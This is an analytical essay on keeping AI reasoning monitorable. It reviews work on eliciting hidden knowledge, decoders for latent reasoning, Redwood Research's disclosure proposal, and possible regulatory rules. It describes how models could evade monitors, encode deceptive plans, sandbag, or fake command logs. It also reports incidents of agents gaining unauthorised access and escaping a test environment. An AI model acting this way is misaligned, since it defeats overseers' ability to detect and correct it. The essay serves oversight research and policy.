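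Reading internal states isn't always the best way to find out what a model knows. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use information that they denied having, such as the user's gender. Writing the beginning of a reply and letting the model finish it was the most effective way to reveal this information. Techniques that read internal states also helped, but less. In *Eliciting hidden knowledge from monitors with NLAs*, natural language autoencoders were better than direct questions at revealing what monitors knew about reward hacking on some data sets, but they were less useful than reading the monitors' chains of thought. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model, instead of an external decoder, to reveal what the model knows.

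Methods for eliciting knowledge work fairly well in some artificial settings, and much better than chance in several. But these experiments test facts that people can easily understand, such as whether a list contains a diamond. The hardest version of ELK concerns an AI that relies on concepts people don't have. Experimenters can't easily test this case, because they need to know the right answers to score the AI's answers.

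### Exposing a deceptive plan and training an honest model

Chen and colleagues argue that maximising mutual information keeps latent reasoning auditable and discourages deception. The first claim is much easier to defend. A decoder that translates well can expose a deceptive plan. An auditor who reads "Stop the audit script from reporting the fault" can block the change before it takes effect. The agent is still dishonest, since it intends to mislead whoever reads the audit, and the translation is valuable because it accurately reveals that intention.

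Requiring states to be decodable does not alone give the model a reason to be honest, so it doesn't support the second claim, that the requirement makes the model less deceptive. "Stop the audit script from reporting the fault" is as easy to decode as "Correct the rounding in the tax calculation", and a reconstruction loss rewards either one if it matches the reference. The loss also doesn't compare the model's reasoning with what the model tells the user, so a model could store a readable plan to lie and then carry it out.

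Decodability could still discourage deception indirectly if developers punish the model for deceptive steps that the decoder reveals. The model might then stop planning deception, or it might learn to store its plans in a form that the decoder translates as something harmless, much as models trained against a monitor learned to write misleading chains of thought. Developers would find it hard to tell which had happened, because the decoded text would look clean either way. It would be safer to use the decoder to detect deception but keep its output out of training, and to test it on planted cases of deception as the model changes.

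Some developers of latent reasoning are more cautious about decoded text. *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (2026) describes a method that also reconstructs text from latent states. Its ethics statement warns that fluent decoded text can be wrong or fail to describe the computation behind an answer, and that nobody has verified that it is useful for auditing.

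## Proposals to make companies report and limit hidden reasoning

In early September 2026, people outside OpenAI learned from a news story, which cited an unnamed source, that Astra used recurrent depth. The LessWrong essay *astra is hard to monitor* collects the reactions. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that this might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. Some of the alarm faded about four hours after the story, when Pachocki said that the depth of OpenAI's frontier models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but outsiders could not check this. Dean Ball, who had joined OpenAI, compared the episode to arguing on social media about a public company's finances instead of relying on audited accounts.

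On 10 September, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) described what an equivalent of those audited accounts might contain.

### What companies would disclose

Companies would publish the rough distribution of opaque serial depth, the measure of hidden consecutive computation described earlier, across all their near-frontier models. Redwood Research defines near-frontier models as general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. The definition includes prototypes that the company never releases, so that the public can keep up with new designs and because a company can drop a hard-to-monitor design more easily while it is still a prototype.

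The report would ideally give the greatest depth among models in regular use and the depth of the most widely used ones, each as a multiple of the depth of some open-weight model. Suppose that model has 120 layers. A company that ran a similar 60-layer block twice would report a multiple of about 1, and one that ran it 20 times would report about 10. Outsiders would learn how deep the model was but not how the company had built it. The company would also publish its method and apply it to the open-weight model, since different methods can give very different depths for the same design. In its work on measuring depth, Redwood Research found no open-weight model with a written chain of thought that had a depth above 17,000, and said it would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that, so a multiple of 10 would stand out.

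Outside evaluators would verify the figures, but they wouldn't necessarily see the architecture. They could interview employees, who would also have a way to report false claims to them. This arrangement protects trade secrets, but it works only if the evaluators hear from someone who knows the design and is willing to contradict the company. Evaluators could be more confident in the figures if they ran the calculation on the model's code themselves.

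Agents that work in teams usually exchange text, but they could exchange vectors. Redwood Research wants companies to disclose whether their agents do this, whether they store shared memories as vectors, and whether one agent receives parts of another's KV cache (the vectors the other agent stored from text it has already processed). Depth is a poor measure of how much agents can tell one another, because sharing a cache could let them communicate a great deal out of sight while adding little depth. Redwood Research also wants companies to disclose when they train a low-depth model on a high-depth model's outputs, because the low-depth model might inherit some of the other's dangers.

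Depth also doesn't reflect changes that come from better training. A company could instead report how much a new method improves the model's performance without a chain of thought, compared with its overall performance. If the two have historically risen point for point on some index of test scores, a method that adds two points overall but six without a chain of thought would probably be increasing hidden reasoning in particular. On 5 December 2026, draganover proposed that every frontier company should publish how its base models' perplexity relates to their no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has done.

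Redwood Research also proposes that companies share evidence about monitorability, perhaps every six months and whenever a new method makes a near-frontier model much deeper. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish what they found. In one suggested test, a model is given an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, and a red team tries to get it to do the harmful task without a monitor noticing. The team starts with a simple instruction, then improves the prompt, and finally fine-tunes the model to evade the monitor. Fine-tuning is included because a model could otherwise do badly at evasion on purpose and look easier to monitor than it is. The experts would also study real misbehaviour, looking for the largest reasoning steps that the model didn't write down.

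Each company would also publish a policy stating which architectures it considers risky, what evidence it would need to approve one, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Ideally, it would disclose roughly how much of its research computing and staff go into such architectures, so that public debate could start before a model existed.

### Weaker and stronger positions

Korbak and colleagues had asked for less in 2025. They wanted developers to agree on standard evaluations of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety documents that accompany new models), and consider the scores when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. A developer that chose an architecture without a monitorable chain of thought would explain the decision in the system card,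 but only if it deployed the model. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written these recommendations. OpenAI has partly met the call for shared evaluations. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (April 2026) released most of the company's test data sets and the code for its main metric.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, recommends that developers, all else equal, prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of steps, until interpretability methods offer similar insight. Its issue brief, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, counts the harm to monitoring as "a significant con" of latent reasoning, but says that other considerations may override its recommendations. A company could therefore build a latent reasoning model and still claim to have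 followed the brief, if it judged the benefits large enough. The Forum declines to recommend that companies publish their models' chains of thought, because public scrutiny might push them to train the reasoning to look nice. Redwood's proposal mostly avoids this problem, since it asks for depth figures and test results.

Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) take a firmer line in *Suspicious Minds*, an article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security. They argue that advances in capability "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability", because AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. They begin with incidents from that year in which OpenAI's internal agents spent several days gaining unauthorised access to systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Google's Gemini broke out of an external test environment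 and hacked several companies.

The Hugging Face investigation supports their argument. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the team had relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. The agents had also faked records of the commands they gave to other software. He argued that if the agents had been capable of extensive latent reasoning, they could have invented a detailed false account without revealing the plan in text. This kind of accountability requires a record that stays reliable when an agent tries to mislead investigators, so it is a stronger reason to preserve written reasoning than researchers' convenience.

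### What companies have promised

OpenAI has made the most specific commitments. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published on 5 March 2026, it committed to reporting both controllability and monitorability in its system cards. It also described avoiding direct optimisation pressure on chains of thought as an "ongoing commitment". In September, OpenAI said in Astra's system card that it would tolerate only a limited further loss of monitoring unless it found other evidence that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. It didn't specify the limit, so nobody outside the company could tell when a model had crossed it.

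Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, added that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". The essay also explains why the March commitment is getting harder to keep. Models now reason while messaging people and other AIs and using tools. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, which makes them harder to separate from the reasoning developers mean to leave unsupervised. A company can also break such a rule by accident. According to *astra is hard to monitor*, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that it had inadvertently put training pressure on its models' chains of thought.

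The broadest and least specific commitment is a four-point plan centred on independent audits and "robust internal controls". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported on 30 September 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed it. The audits could verify depth figures if the companies and their auditors decided to include them.

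### A rule that keeps reasoning in text

Regulators or companies that wanted to go beyond disclosure could require models to keep their reasoning in text. But a model might still use ordinary words as a code for its vectors. Redwood Research designed its definition of a readable point to exclude such codes. Under this definition, developers can't modify the model to treat its tokens, whose meanings come from human text, as some other kind of data. They also can't pass gradients back through the tokens, since many small adjustments could give words meanings that no reader would guess.

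The rule would also need a limit on depth, because every transformer does some reasoning between tokens. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he wasn't too worried about a model with twice as many effective layers as GPT-4, but feared that models would gradually move towards a large number of loops. With a numerical cap, companies would know where to stop, and they could check a design against the cap before spending anything on training.

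But a model could comply and still be hard to monitor. Redwood's definition allows any normal reinforcement learning, even if the resulting text is illegible. OpenAI expects monitorability to decline as models scale, and better pretraining contributes to this without adding depth. A rule requiring models to reason in text would therefore prevent the largest sudden loss of oversight but would not stop this gradual decline.

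### A rule that allows decodable latent reasoning

The alternative is to allow latent reasoning if a decoder can read it. This rule could fit into Redwood's proposed policies, which would have to specify what evidence is enough to permit a risky architecture. To be useful, the rule would have to settle at least five issues.

If the company trains the decoder together with the model, the two can come to share a code, as the autoencoder experiments showed. An independent auditor should therefore train a separate decoder and keep its output out of the model's training. The auditor would need access to the model's internal vectors, which is much more intrusive than interviewing employees.

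The rule would also have to specify what text the decoder should produce. Worked solutions are unsuitable for the reasons given earlier, so auditors could use planted cases that the company hasn't seen, such as a copied answer or an altered log.

A threshold based on average decoder loss would miss rare events, so the rule should count failures on whole chains. A decoder that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, reads a 20-step chain without a mistake only $0.99^{20} \approx 82\%$ of the time. Rare failures also take many tests to rule out. If a decoder passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate $p$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

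$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Auditors would need about 300 tests with no failures to show a failure rate below 1%, and about 3,000 to show one below 0.1%. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of cases they tested. The decoder should also do clearly better than one given the conversation but not the latent states. RealGuard's decoder wrote acceptable explanations 84% of the time without the latent states, so reaching a fixed pass mark of 80% would not have shown that it was using them.

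Auditors could next edit decoded steps and run control edits, as described earlier, to test whether the model causally uses those steps. Auditors should also look for reasoning that the decoder misses. The rule could even require companies to keep a permanent restriction like the one tested on DiffusionGemma, which lets only a few readable tokens pass from one step to the next.

Finally, the approval has to expire, because further reinforcement learning could move reasoning into parts of the state that the decoder ignores. A small change to Coconut's training schedule was enough to make its latent states almost unnecessary. Testing again after each substantial round of training would be safer than testing every six months, since a company can retrain a model several times in that period.

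No latent reasoning model in the studies described here has passed a test this demanding. DiffusionGemma comes closest, but the two monitoring tests most relevant to deception gave no usable results. For now, the text rule with a depth cap is easier to enforce, and a decodability test makes more sense as a way to qualify for an exception than as the general standard. This approach is close to the Forum's position but would replace "all else equal" with conditions that somebody could check.

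### Objections and replies

Either rule could make models slower or less capable. RealGuard's latent reasoning was about fourteen times faster than the written version, and a company might find a similar speedup in a frontier model. The Forum describes a developer that turns down a slight gain in capability because it would make the chain of thought much less legible, but this example doesn't settle what a developer should do when the gain is large. Pachocki expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to limit AI progress more and more. If so, a faster model that nobody can monitor may not be usable any sooner. That argument is persuasive only for companies that would hold such a model back.

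Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objects to the goal itself, arguing that legible chains of thought were always too fragile to be a long-term basis for safety and that coordinating everyone around them is a mistake. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a safeguard's eventual failure isn't a reason to break it early, while it is useful and has no replacement. Another OpenAI employee, known as roon, predicted that monitors based on interpretability would match or beat chain-of-thought monitors within a year. Greenblatt thought this might happen only because chains of thought had lost nearly all their value. Shavit's point seems right for the next few years, but Achiam's is a good reason to write rules that can expire. Korbak and colleagues were also wary of firm commitments, because some kinds of training on the reasoning itself might turn out to make models much safer.

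Competitors may not comply with these proposals. Disclosure can help when companies would otherwise abandon monitorability because they wrongly believe a rival already has. Several OpenAI researchers feared this would happen after the Astra story, and a verified depth figure would have corrected the mistaken belief. Such a figure would not restrain a company determined to go ahead, and rivals might learn from it that a technique works. Achiam also warned that publishing technical methods spreads advanced capabilities. Redwood Research accepts that its proposal would reveal some intellectual property but considers it worthwhile.

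For companies that refuse, Pachocki wants widely mandated safety standards, enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies. Delaney, Guest and Araujo argue in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* that governments have a reason to get involved because monitoring may matter more for public safety as AI takes on higher-stakes work. Developers of open-weight models can't hide their architectures in any case. Redwood Research calculated that one such model, Kimi-K3, has much more depth per layer than standard transformers, and called the design somewhat concerning.

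Companies can game any measure they are required to meet. A developer could get around a depth cap by making each step do more computation or by letting agents share caches. It could satisfy a decodability rule by training states that decode well while keeping the important reasoning elsewhere. The information reward that Bakker and Anwar propose avoids training against a monitor, but a high score is weaker evidence that an overseer can understand the reasoning once a company trains on it. Auditors can reduce gaming by using tests that developers haven't trained on and changing them regularly. They can also compare measures that are hard to game at the same time, such as depth, performance without a chain of thought, and the share of planted misbehaviour that a monitor catches.
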